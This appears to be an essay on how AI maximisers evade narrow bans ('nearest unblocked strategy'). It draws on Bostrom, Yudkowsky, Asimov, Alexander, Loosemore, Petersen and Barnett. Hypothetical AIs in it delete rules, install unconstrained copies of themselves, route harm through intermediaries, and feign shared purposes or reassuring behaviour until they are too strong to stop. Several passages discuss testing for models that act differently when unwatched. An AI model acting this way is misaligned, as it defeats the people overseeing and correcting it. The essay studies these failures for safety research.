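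Bostrom's first step lies somewhere in between. A single facial injection is a modest medical act, but doing it to everyone takes enormous power and a willingness to abandon every ordinary way of making people smile. The summary attributes the programmers' oversight to their biases and filters. People who hear the goal think of funny jokes and don't consider paralysis, while an AI without those filters may see only an efficient method. (Bostrom replies to the objection that the AI would know what people meant by arguing that it would still pursue the goal in its code.)

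### Sedation and changes to the person

Perverse instantiation is an old theme. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares it to stories about genies and King Midas, and cites Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) as an early application to AI. In Williamson's story, robots called humanoids are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over people's work and forbid anything that might hurt them. Many people find this life unbearable, and the humanoids operate on the brains of those who resist to make them content.

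Like Bostrom's first step, the story involves a badly chosen goal and no later ban, but it also shows that broadening a goal can make the outcome worse. If "harm" meant only bodily injury, the humanoids would have no reason of their own to treat someone who was safe but miserable. Once it includes misery, they can reduce that misery by giving the person more freedom or by changing the person so that the lack of freedom no longer hurts. More freedom would expose the person to injury again, so surgery serves the directive better. Programmers who noticed that their AI was ignoring distress might well add distress to its definition of harm, which would give it a reason to sedate people.

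All of these stories involve the same choice between improving people's circumstances and altering the people. Paralysed faces, electrodes and surgery all alter people so that they meet the measure. Hibbard (2014) concedes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. In his example, an AI first earns its reward by helping someone, then operates on that person's brain so that the AI is rewarded whether or not it helps. He also links the problem to perverse instantiation.

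His remedy concerns whose judgement the AI uses and when. In a simplified version of his notation, let *u* be a person's values and *h* the person's experiences, each with a label for the time:

- If the AI maximises *u*(later) applied to *h*(later), it scores the future by what people will think of it when it arrives. It can raise the score by improving their experiences or by altering their values.
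- If it maximises *u*(now) applied to *h*(later), it scores the same future by the values people hold today. Altering their values later gains it nothing.

For instance, a woman who dreads having electrodes in her brain might rate that future at 0 today, on a scale from 0 to 1, but would rate it at 1 after the operation. The AI gets a reward for operating on her under the first formula but not under the second. In Williamson's story, the second formula would have counted the objections people made before their surgery.

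To obtain the ratings, Hibbard would have the AI learn a detailed model of each person as they are now. Each model would explore a simulation of the future, with pictures and sound, and score it. The AI would average these scores over everyone alive at the start, so it would have no reason to create new people who were easier to please.

This changes the measure and covers a whole class of failures, whereas separate bans on paralysis, electrodes and surgery would each cover only one. But people's values change for good reasons, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to run the world by outdated ones. He therefore wants the AI to relearn people's values regularly, and accepts that this carries some risk. The ratings may also miss some harms, because in his design the simulated person explores only a short period at the end of each possible future. An AI that searched hard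 for high ratings might find futures that look and sound good during that period but are bad in ways the person never encounters.

### Unintended solutions that people welcome

Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation depends on what the people who set a goal intended. But people use AI largely to find solutions they haven't thought of, and they can't have specifically intended those solutions. A chess program is useful to a grandmaster because some of its moves are surprising. If every unintended way of reaching a goal were perverse, the term would cover many of the best results that AI can offer.

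The AI's attitude also doesn't separate the good surprises from the bad. A commenter on the reading-group post distinguishes fictional genies, who trick people on purpose to teach them a lesson about rash wishes, from agents that pursue exactly the stated goal and violate unstated ones as a side effect. The AI in the smile stories and the chess program both belong to the second group. The chess program's surprises are good because winning within the rules is nearly all that a chess player wants from a move, while the AI's are bad because a smile is a small part of what people want from a happy life.

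This suggests that an unintended solution is welcome when it serves the purpose behind the goal and sacrifices nothing else that people value. A new style of comedy that made millions of people laugh would pass this test even if no programmer had foreseen it. Paralysing their faces into smiles would fail, because people would not be amused and would lose control of their own faces. The result depends on whose purpose is considered. Eurisko's use of warships as fuel tenders, for example, suited Lenat but not the tournament directors.

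The simplest way to apply the test is to describe the plan to the people it would affect and ask whether they want it. They have to understand the plan and answer before the AI acts, since a patient with electrodes in the pleasure centres may approve of almost anything. Timing matters in Hibbard's formula for the same reason.

It also matters whether the AI maximises human approval or only needs it before acting. Hibbard's 2004 proposal had the AI maximise approval, which would give a powerful AI a reason to manufacture it. If people can instead review and refuse a plan, they may reject it even if it scores very highly. But an AI seeking permission might describe its plan misleadingly, a possibility Yudkowsky set aside in the heroin story.

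## How can an agent keep a ban on harm while people are harmed?

An agent can contribute to somebody's death in ways that don't count as harm under a ban on harming people. Such a ban seems harder to evade than one on heroin or on paralysing faces, because it covers the result people want to prevent and not just one way of causing it. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov built several plots on ways around such a ban. His robots follow Three Laws, and the First Law forbids them to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires them to obey human orders and the Third to protect themselves, in each case unless this conflicts with a higher law.

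### The dropped weight and the poisoned milk

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers sometimes work in gamma radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, so officials obtain some robots whose First Law forbids injuring humans but not letting them come to harm. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), an analysis of the stories for computing professionals, describes the gap this opens. A robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it was fast and strong enough to catch it in time. Letting go would not count as injuring anyone, because the robot could still prevent the injury. Once the weight was falling, the robot could choose not to catch it, because the shortened law allows inaction.

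Nobody dies this way in the story. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, raises the possibility to show why her colleagues must find a modified robot that is hiding among 62 others. Her example works only if the law applies to each action separately, based on what the robot could still do. If the law also depended on what the robot was going to do, dropping a weight that it didn't intend to catch would already break it.

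In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley describes how someone could use two robots to poison a person. The poisoner tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve it. Neither robot needs to know about the poisoning. Baley concludes that the First Law forbids only what a robot *knows* will injure people, and he accuses roboticists of fraud for leaving that out.

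Clarke calls the result murder, but according to SuperSummary's study guide *The Naked Sun*, the two-robot method is an argument that Baley puts to a roboticist, Jothan Leebig. Leebig does trick robots into poisoning the planet's security chief, but the chief survives. Milicia (2019), in *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov*, calls the poisoning nearly fatal, and SuperSummary explains that the dose was so large that the victim vomited most of it. In the murder Baley has come to solve, Leebig arranges for a robot to hand its detachable arm to a woman who is quarrelling with her husband, and she kills him with it.

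Leebig, not the robots, looks for a way round the First Law in these crimes, and the robots are his unwitting tools. An AI following a nearest unblocked strategy would be in Leebig's position, with other machines and people as its tools. The AI in the heroin story was already in that position when it planned to build a separate machine and then to pay humans.

### Curing cancer without killing anybody

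Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a layperson's guide loosely based on Bostrom's book, applies the same idea to an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer. The AI looks for a plan that eliminates as much cancer as possible, as quickly as possible and with the highest probability of success. Launching every nuclear missile does well on all three criteria, because it would kill everyone who could have cancer.

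The programmers therefore tell the AI to cure cancer but "make sure not to kill anybody". It still prefers the missiles. Obeying the rule and looking for medicines would give it a 50% chance of success within five years, while deleting the rule from its own code and launching the missiles would make success certain today. The programmers forbid it to reprogram itself, so it installs a copy of itself, without the rule, on another supercomputer. They could forbid that too. When Clarke tries to complete Asimov's laws, he adds a similar ban on robots helping to make robots that are not subject to the laws.

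The AI has reason to delete the rule only because the rule is outside its goal. If killing people instead lowered its score, the AI would judge a plan to delete that penalty by its current objective, which would still count the killings that followed as an enormous loss. Making the rule part of the objective therefore removes the first loophole. The second remains if the penalty covers only killings by the AI itself, because the copy would launch the missiles.

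The AI might also kill people indirectly, by releasing a deadly virus. Alexander grants that no human judge would acquit a murderer because the killing was indirect, but he points out that judges interpret the law with common sense. He then tries a stricter rule, "cure cancer without causing any humans to die". If the cure saves a million people, one of them will no doubt go on to murder someone, so the cure will have caused a death and the rule forbids it. He can safely assume such a murder, because even at a rate of one a year per 100,000 people, the survivors would commit about ten in the first year.

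In ordinary English, someone who releases a deadly virus has killed people. The virus is a loophole only if the programmers had to replace "kill" with something narrower that a machine can check. Alexander admits that this sounds like a "stoned freshman philosophy student", but he thinks it may be a hard problem for a computer that follows instructions exactly as written.

### Five indirect routes

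Suppose designers forbid a robot to hand anyone a drink it expects will kill them within a day. The ban covers only the last step before the death, and the robot can get around it in at least five ways.

| Route | What the robot does | Why the ban does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Sees someone pick up a poisoned glass and gives no warning | It hands over nothing |
| Intermediary | Poisons the milk and pays a waiter to serve it | The waiter hands over the glass |
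| Division of the act | Poisons the milk and leaves it for a second robot, which serves it unawares | The robot that hands over the glass does not expect a death |
| Delay | Serves a poison that takes a month to work | The death comes too late |
| Risk | Serves milk that has a 1 in 100 chance of being lethal | It does not expect any particular glass to kill |

Risk can add up, even though it may look like the mildest of these. If the robot serves 500 such glasses, it should expect about five deaths, and the chance that everybody survives is less than 1%. Yet each time it serves one, it can correctly claim that the drink will almost certainly do no harm.

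An agent can also combine the routes. Calvin's robot divides a killing into two steps and makes the second an omission. Alexander's virus is an intermediary that acts after a delay. Such combinations make it hard to patch the ban one route at a time. For example, extending the time limit from a day to a year would cover an agent that serves a slow poison itself, but not one that has a waiter serve it.

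The designers might instead forbid the robot any action without which a death would not have happened. This covers the waiter, the second robot and the slow poison. But the death also wouldn't have happened if a farmer hadn't milked the cow, a factory hadn't made the glass, or a doctor hadn't cured the victim of pneumonia the year before. A robot under this ban could do none of those jobs. It could hardly do anything for anyone, since everybody dies eventually and the robot's help would usually have affected when and how.

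The broader ban still has a gap. If two robots each add a lethal dose to the same glass, neither breaks the ban, because the victim would have died even without its dose. An agent could therefore poison someone and still comply by making sure that there was a second poisoner.

If the broader ban also covers omissions, the robot could be left with nothing it may do. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl as he snatches her from the path of a tractor. This injures her slightly, but she would have died if he had done nothing. Clarke notes that in many of the stories any action involves some risk to a human, so a useful robot has to judge how far it may bend the laws. In a later novel, Asimov adds that harm through action generally outweighs harm through inaction, other things being roughly equal. A strong duty to prevent harm also has dangers. Williamson's humanoids,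 for example, operate on unhappy people to make them content.

### Intention, foresight and allowing harm

Courts must deal with all five routes without either of these bans. They commonly start by asking whether the death would have happened without the defendant's act. They then narrow the answer with further tests, several of which have counterparts in ethics. An agent would need a lot of information to apply these tests.

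One test is whether the agent intends the harm. In the missile plan, the deaths are the means of ending cancer, because some survivors would still have the disease. The murder by a cured patient contributes nothing to the cure. The test would therefore separate Alexander's two cases correctly, forbidding the missiles and allowing the medicine. To apply it, an agent would have to represent which results make its plan work, as well as which results will follow. A programmer might approximate this by checking whether the plan would score as highly if the deaths did not occur.

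However, banning only intended harm would allow too much harm. Suppose the AI builds a factory for its cancer drug, and the waste poisons a town's water and kills people. The deaths don't help to cure cancer, and the plan would score just as well without them. An AI that was indifferent to bystanders could therefore do great harm without intending any.

A ban on foreseeable harm would cover the factory. To apply it, the agent needs an estimate of how likely each option is to harm people and a threshold for acceptable risk. But a murder by a cured patient is also foreseeable, in the sense that at least one of a million survivors will probably commit one. Courts avoid blaming the doctor partly because another adult's free and deliberate act usually breaks the chain of responsibility. They also consider whether the risk was reasonable given the benefits, and a cure that saves a million lives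 easily meets that standard.

That exception for other people's choices would protect an agent that paid a waiter to serve poison, so the law limits it. Someone who hires or encourages a killer is also guilty, and someone who uses an unsuspecting waiter to serve the poison is treated as the killer. To draw these distinctions, the agent would need a model of what other people know, what they are free to do and how much its own conduct has influenced them.

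The remaining distinction is between doing harm and allowing it. In English and American law, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. But a parent has a duty to their child, and a person who creates a danger has a duty to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Calvin's robot would be guilty on the same principle, because it created the danger by letting go of the weight.

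An agent has to choose a baseline for comparison, which is difficult. If the robot compares its options just after letting go, the weight is already falling, so standing still changes nothing. But if it compares them before letting go, the plan to drop the weight and not catch it kills someone who would otherwise have lived. An agent that applied the ban to whole plans rather than single steps would avoid this loophole, as long as it planned far enough ahead to include the catch.

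Philosophers also disagree about how much the distinction matters. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it makes no moral difference in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other plans to do the same, but as he comes in he sees the child slip and go under, and he watches him drown. Rachels thought them equally bad. A defender of the distinction can reply that both men want the child dead, and that this shared malice may hide a difference that matters in other cases.

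Each test also gives a maximiser something new to evade. If the ban covers only harm that the agent knows about, as in Baley's version of the First Law, the agent can comply by never testing the milk. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They can do this because a judge looks at the whole case afterwards and doesn't have to rely on the defendant's account of what counted as harm. An agent that applied the tests to itself while searching for the highest score would have no independent judge to review its choices.

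### Keeping to the letter of a tariff

The American tariff on imported light trucks is a good example of Yudkowsky's point on Arbital about businesses that keep only to the letter of the law, for which he gives no case himself. The tariff has been 25% since the 1960s. For years, importers paid only 4% by shipping trucks without their cargo beds and adding the beds after arrival. The customs service closed that loophole in 1980.

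Ford later found another way to avoid the 25% duty on cargo vans. According to the US Department of Justice, between 2009 and 2013 Ford imported Transit Connect cargo vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats so that they would count as passenger vehicles, which carried a 2.5% duty. Ford had the seats removed after the vans cleared customs. This reduced the duty on a $20,000 van from $5,000 to $500. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the vans were cargo vehicles, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims.

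The importers followed a pattern close to the one in the stories. They kept the product and the purpose, changed just enough to qualify for a lower rate, and did something similar again after the authorities closed the first gap. Ford also divided the act into two steps, importing a van with seats and then removing them, each of which is innocent on its own. Ford presumably expected no penalty for this, as Yudkowsky's claim requires, but Ford was mistaken.

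One case can't support his claim that this happens "very often". The public hears about companies that avoid a duty when somebody investigates them, but rarely about companies that pay it. Several Japanese manufacturers responded to the trade barriers by building trucks in American factories, which is roughly what a protective tariff is meant to encourage, so in Yudkowsky's scheme they moved to an acceptable option.

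The tariff case also suggests that the analogy between people and algorithms is only partial. Ford's managers and lawyers knew what the tariff was for and could plan a series of steps to avoid it. Trained networks may or may not be able to do this in the same way. Ford also faced judges who could consider the van's purpose as well as its seats. A formula that deducts points for listed events can't do that, so in this respect people probably have less room for evasion than the AI in the stories.

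People's motives matter even more. Ford had no reason to pay a 25% duty except the penalty for avoiding it, so it looked for a way out. Most people, by contrast, have no wish to kill and wouldn't do so even if they found a loophole in the law against homicide. Alexander's AI looks for a loophole because it cares only about curing cancer, and the ban on killing is an obstacle to that. The tariff case is therefore evidence only about agents that have no reason of their own to respect what a ban protects. Whether an AI would be such an agent depends on what else it values.

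## Does it matter if the system understands what was meant?

Alexander's AI would launch every nuclear missile to get rid of cancer, and many people object that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it. The same objection applies to the AI that floods people's brains with opiates. It has to understand neurology, language and politics to get that far, so it must also understand that people who ask for happiness don't want to lie twitching while a machine looks after their bodies. If it couldn't work that out, the objection goes, it would be too stupid to defeat its programmers. On this view, no machine could be so capable and still misunderstand so badly what people meant.

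### Loosemore's objection

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gives the fullest version of this objection. The title refers to an example by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore remarks that we would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed making humanity happy by rewiring everybody's brain, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

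His main argument is that the AI would know it is fallible. It knows that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its reasoning short when resources run out, which can change the answer. When its own engineers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error, it can carry on only by treating its conclusion as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore calls the assumption that an AI would do this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a real AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak considerations settle each decision together, as he thinks they do in human brains, and no single faulty goal statement can determine what it does.

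The LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, also argues that a machine which ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has presumably ignored evidence before, and probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt". If so, on this argument, it would never have learned enough to become dangerous.

Loosemore also proposes a safeguard called checking code, which would compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended and stop any plan that did not match. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this without first asking their permission. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, when a designer could easily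 rank it lower.

### Knowing and caring

The usual reply is that the AI understands what people want. According to a comment on Loosemore's essay, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky's AI would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It would go ahead anyway because nobody had programmed it to want what they want. Another commenter calls the definition of benevolence in the AI's code B001, and what people actually mean by the word B002. An AI that maximises B001 may know all about B002, but it would not switch because that would produce less B001.

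Bostrom gives the same answer in a passage of *Superintelligence* that IEET quotes. The AI may well understand that its programmers did not mean electrodes, but it would care about their meaning "only instrumentally", as a means to the goal it already has. For example, it might study what they meant so that it could pretend to share their purpose until it was too strong to stop, in which case a better understanding of people would make it harder to catch.

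People also know of purposes they don't adopt. MIRI's technical agenda gives the example of contraception. Someone who learns that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction does not conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

A calculation shows what a protest can and cannot change. Suppose a drip would score 90 for pleasure and a programme of jokes would score 20. One AI maximises pleasure. Another counts pleasure only if it is of a kind the programmers meant. Before anybody protests, this second AI puts the chance that the programmers would accept the drip at 50%. After the protest, both AIs put it at 1%.

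| What the AI maximises | Drip, before the protest | Drip, after the protest | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Pleasure of a kind the programmers meant | 45 | 0.9 | 20 |

Both AIs learn the same thing from the protest, but only the AI that gives weight to what the programmers meant changes its plan. That AI also has a reason to ask first. It has an even chance of getting permission for the drip and will tell jokes if refused, so asking has an expected value of 55, compared with 45 for going ahead without asking. The pleasure maximiser gains nothing by asking and may lose its chance to act.

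This answers Loosemore's charge of incoherence. An AI that knows it is fallible will double-check whether the drip produces pleasure, and the engineers' protests are not evidence that it doesn't. The argument about the AI's childhood fails for a similar reason, since an AI can be right about chemistry and medicine and still have a goal nobody wanted it to have. Loosemore does refute a cruder version of the story, in which the AI starts with a sensible understanding of happiness and wrongly concludes that people would enjoy being drugged against their will.

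His point about checking code is better. As with Hibbard's proposal, needing people's approval before acting differs from maximising it, and an AI that needed approval would have to ask about the brain surgery too. One commenter suggested that it could obtain consent by stages, offering slightly tastier food, then something slightly more pleasant, until people had agreed to every step leading to the drip. Loosemore replied that the AI would also have to ask before trying to persuade anyone. That would work if the programmers could define persuasion, but any honest answer to a question may persuade somebody of something. Another LessWrong commenter accepted that people can probably guard against each particular failure, but doubted that they could think of all of them in advance. Rules about asking therefore have the same problem as the narrow ban.

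### Why not tell it to do what people mean?

Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, argues in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that programmers can't avoid these problems just by giving the AI the single goal of doing what they mean, even if it will eventually understand people very well. They have to write the goal into an early and fairly ignorant version of the AI, so they can't use the later version's understanding to write it. By the time the AI understands what they mean, it already has a goal, and it will judge any proposal to change that goal by the goal it has.

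The argument is sound for an AI that receives its goal as code and keeps it permanently. It is weaker if the AI learns language before programmers set its goal, because they can then use the AI's knowledge of language to express that goal. Bensinger has since criticised his own essay, partly because it seems to assume that people could give an advanced AI a hand-written utility function.

### Petersen's route from complex goals to ethics

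Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a philosophical reason why an AI that knows what was meant could come to care about it. He starts by noting that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because the AI has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers can't answer all these questions in advance, so the AI has to work out the rest of its goal.

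An AI that tries to learn its own final goal faces what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If it corrects the goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, it can't tell when it has got the answer right, so its goal merely changes and it isn't learning. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The AI fills in its goal so that its aims and its beliefs about the world fit together as well as possible. He thinks this is how people gradually discover what they want from life.

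Petersen next argues that an agent must be coherent over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman called Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books an operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is hardly a single agent, and that an agent has to treat its future selves as partners in its plans.

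Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between a future self and a successor for software that can copy and rewrite itself. The AI will therefore see itself and its successors as links in a chain that shares one purpose. Its designers are earlier links in that chain, so it will interpret its goal in the light of theirs. Since nobody wants paperclips that no one can use, it will make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former boss, the AI will see that her purposes are connected to other people's, with no sharp boundaries between them. Petersen thinks that reconciling everyone's goals in this way plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

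The step backwards is the weakest. An AI has a clear reason to want its successors to share its goals, because successors that share them can help achieve them. It doesn't get the same benefit from adopting its predecessors' goals. No sharp line divides a family's generations either, but a farmer's granddaughter can know exactly what her grandfather wanted for the farm and still decide to sell it.

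Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument relies on six claims, five that he finds in Bostrom's work and one of his own. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that result. He also makes an exception for an AI whose goal is so simple that it has nothing left to work out. The AI in the heroin story is probably such a case, because the programmers install a definite function over brain states. His argument applies more to an AI left to decide for itself what "happiness" means.

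### What the story of the wish machine claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argued that language models such as GPT-4 were evidence against part of the older case. He focused on whether people could obtain a function that they can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. This would be more useful than an AI that merely understands human values, which might lie about them or say nothing. He thought GPT-4 was on the way to providing such a function, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their literal words meant something else. He did not claim that it cared about maximising human value. He criticised MIRI's researchers, who had expected such a function to be hard to obtain, for not becoming more optimistic when it started to look easy.

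He supports this with a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as a portrayal of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

The people Barnett criticised replied that he had misread them. Soares has written that most of the problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less of it in choosing the target. Bensinger pointed to a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky told a version of the heroin story where the AI clearly understands what people want. It asks its programmers in plain English whether it may inject people with heroin. Later it becomes able to predict that they would object to its plan for altering brains, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring.

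In the 2024 comment described earlier, Yudkowsky defended his 2007 story of the Outcome Pump by saying it was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences. A reviewer of Barnett's post was unconvinced and thought it implausible for Yudkowsky to deny that the story was a parable about AI.

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand a wish. He calls it a genie for which "no wish is safe", and contrasts it with a person who hears the same plea for help and already knows that the mother should come out alive and unburned. The Pump acts only on what the user has entered. MIRI's researchers are right that this doesn't imply an advanced AI would fail to understand people.

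But the Pump also does exactly what its function specifies, within the limits of its power. The story takes for granted that the Pump will pursue its function, so the only difficulty left is writing down what the user wants. Barnett thinks language models have reduced that difficulty, and he is right that it is the problem in this story. His opponents can reply that real systems have another problem, which the Pump doesn't have, but they need other stories or other evidence to show it.

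Barnett's case is also strong on timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that had been true, language ability would have arrived too late for programmers to use it. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect it so early. Another participant in the debate recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. But GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so this prediction is weak evidence of what people expected in 2007.

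It is less clear that a language model's judgements could safely serve as the goal of a maximiser. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 10,000. That might be good enough for an assistant that proposes one plan a week, since it would take almost 200 years to propose 10,000. A system that compared a billion plans would include about 100,000 misjudged ones in its search, and if some of those were mistakenly given very high scores, it would tend to choose one of them. About a year later, Barnett restated the argument as a claim about behaviour, saying that current language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and don't pursue a literal reading to an extreme. That is evidence about systems that, as far as anyone could tell, were not searching through a billion plans.

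### The argument since 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in a form that doesn't depend on programmers writing a goal by hand. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training, and that training rewards behaviour without determining what the system will end up wanting. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweet food when sugar was a useful source of energy, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI could likewise acquire preferences that led to good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it had more options, even if it understood its makers' intentions perfectly throughout.

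This version avoids Barnett's objection, but if nobody knows what training will make an AI want, it is harder to predict that the AI will take the nearest unblocked strategy, or any other particular one. In the heroin story, readers knew exactly what the AI wanted and could work out its next move.

One answer to worries about such strange motives is that an AI doesn't need perfect values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes building systems that follow instructions safely, and argues that this leaves much more room for error. On this account, an AI's long-term aims matter less than its motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour. An AI with odd tastes could still be safe if it firmly refused to drug people.

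That would make indifference less dangerous, because the AI would have its own reason to refuse. But the proposal depends on refusals generalising broadly enough. An AI that refuses to give people heroin but is willing to pay someone else to do it has too narrow a motive, which is how the trouble began in the original story.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI manipulating people and seizing resources reveal more about us than about language models. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari on television, describing how GPT-4 failed a CAPTCHA and went to a website where people can be hired for odd jobs. The essay's argument may explain why this anecdote spread so widely, but it doesn't show whether a system that meets an obstacle will look for an intermediary, since a story told for bad reasons can still be true.

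### Telling misunderstanding from indifference

A simple way to classify the stories is to ask whether the AI would change its plan if somebody told it everything relevant, including what people wanted.

| Story | What the AI is missing | Would telling it change the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots and the poisoned milk | The fact that the drink is lethal | Yes |
| A vase robot that tries to learn from its first few patches | The wider wish behind the patches | Yes |
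| The dropped weight | Nothing | No |
| Heroin and altered brains | Nothing, by the end | No |
| Paralysed faces and electrodes | Nothing, on Bostrom's account | No |
| Tiny smiling faces | Nothing; its goal counts them as smiles | No |

The maximisers in these stories are indifferent to what was meant, so the objection that a clever AI would know better doesn't refute them. The poisoned milk story depends on the robot not knowing a fact about the drink, and a robot that investigated the drink would be harder to trick. Armstrong's learning robot misunderstands its owners, so greater intelligence should help, provided that the robot is trying to do what they want.

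Trained systems are harder to classify because they may have learned one concept for answering questions and another for choosing actions. Suppose a model trained not to recommend heroin is about to recommend cocaine instead. Researchers could first ask it whether the people who imposed the ban would accept that recommendation. If it predicts that they would, and drops the plan when they correct it, it had misunderstood them. If it predicts that they would object and recommends cocaine anyway, its understanding of what they want isn't controlling its behaviour. The researchers should use unfamiliar cases, so that the model can't repeat an answer from its training.

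If the model predicts an objection and holds back, the result is harder to interpret. The model may care about the objection, or, like Bostrom's AI, it may be holding back because it expects the researchers to stop it. The researchers would have to repeat the test when the model had good reason to believe that nobody was watching and that it could get away with the plan.

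## What kind of search do the stories need?

An AI that understands a ban but doesn't care about its purpose will get around the ban only if something leads it to another way of reaching its goal. The stories mostly assume this search happens. Yudkowsky's Arbital page is more careful and lists three preconditions for the pattern. He probably added them in response to Christiano's comments, since he ends that exchange by promising to edit the page to say where the problem comes from.

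### The three preconditions

The first precondition is that the AI either is a consequentialist, which picks actions for their results, or runs some other search in which whatever promoted the forbidden action would also promote a similar one. For example, a ban on heroin does not remove the reason to choose cocaine.

The AI must also be working in a rich domain, where the forbidden action has so many similar alternatives that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain. If an agent's objective penalises it for playing in the centre, we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is nearly equivalent, since the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two. Yudkowsky thinks that in the real world, an AI that can't use heroin is very likely to find some other chemical or trick that is nearly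 equivalent.

Finally, people must lack an exact specification of what they value in that domain. Chess is rich, and no human player can always identify the winning move, but programmers can state exactly which final positions count as wins. A strange move that leads to checkmate is still a good move, so programmers don't need to keep adding patches to define good play.

Yudkowsky's second chess example shows that the pattern may need very little search. A very early program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid this, it might well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons. The program is a poor maximiser and its habit doesn't help it win, but the ban doesn't remove the cause of the habit. The left edge is only a reasonable guess, though, whereas we can work out a maximiser's next choice from its scores.

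Engineers now often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, instead of writing the objective by hand. This doesn't remove the third precondition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict the existing labels well and still be unreliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation leads to. The results include repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poor.

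### Two tacit assumptions

The stories also assume that the AI's goal stays fixed, so a ban changes its scores but not what it pursues. Loosemore and Petersen both describe AIs that would revise their goals. The assumption may also fail in training, because a penalty works by changing the network, and that change might affect what the network pursues as well as what it avoids.

The other tacit assumption is that the penalty applies in full to listed events and not at all to anything else, however similar. A nurse who has been told not to give a patient heroin would hesitate before offering cocaine, but the AI in the story doesn't.

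Suppose that heroin scores 5, cocaine 4.9 and telling jokes 1, and that the programmers set a penalty of 100 for heroin. If the penalty also applied to similar actions in proportion to their similarity, cocaine would need to count as only 4% similar to heroin to lose 4 points and fall below jokes. A maximiser would then tell jokes. But somebody would have to define similarity, and that definition could be as flawed as the ban.

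| Story | Search by consequences | Rich domain | No exact specification | Goal stays fixed | No cost near the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and blue vases | Yes | Barely: one unlisted vase is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heroin, cocaine and altered brains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paralysed faces, then brain stimulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny smiling faces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant, as there is no ban |
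| Missiles and viruses to end cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dropped weight | Only if the robot plans the death | No | No: the full First Law covers it | Only if the robot plans the death | Yes |
| The poisoned milk | Yes, by the poisoner | No | No: the robots lack a fact | Yes, for the poisoner | Yes |

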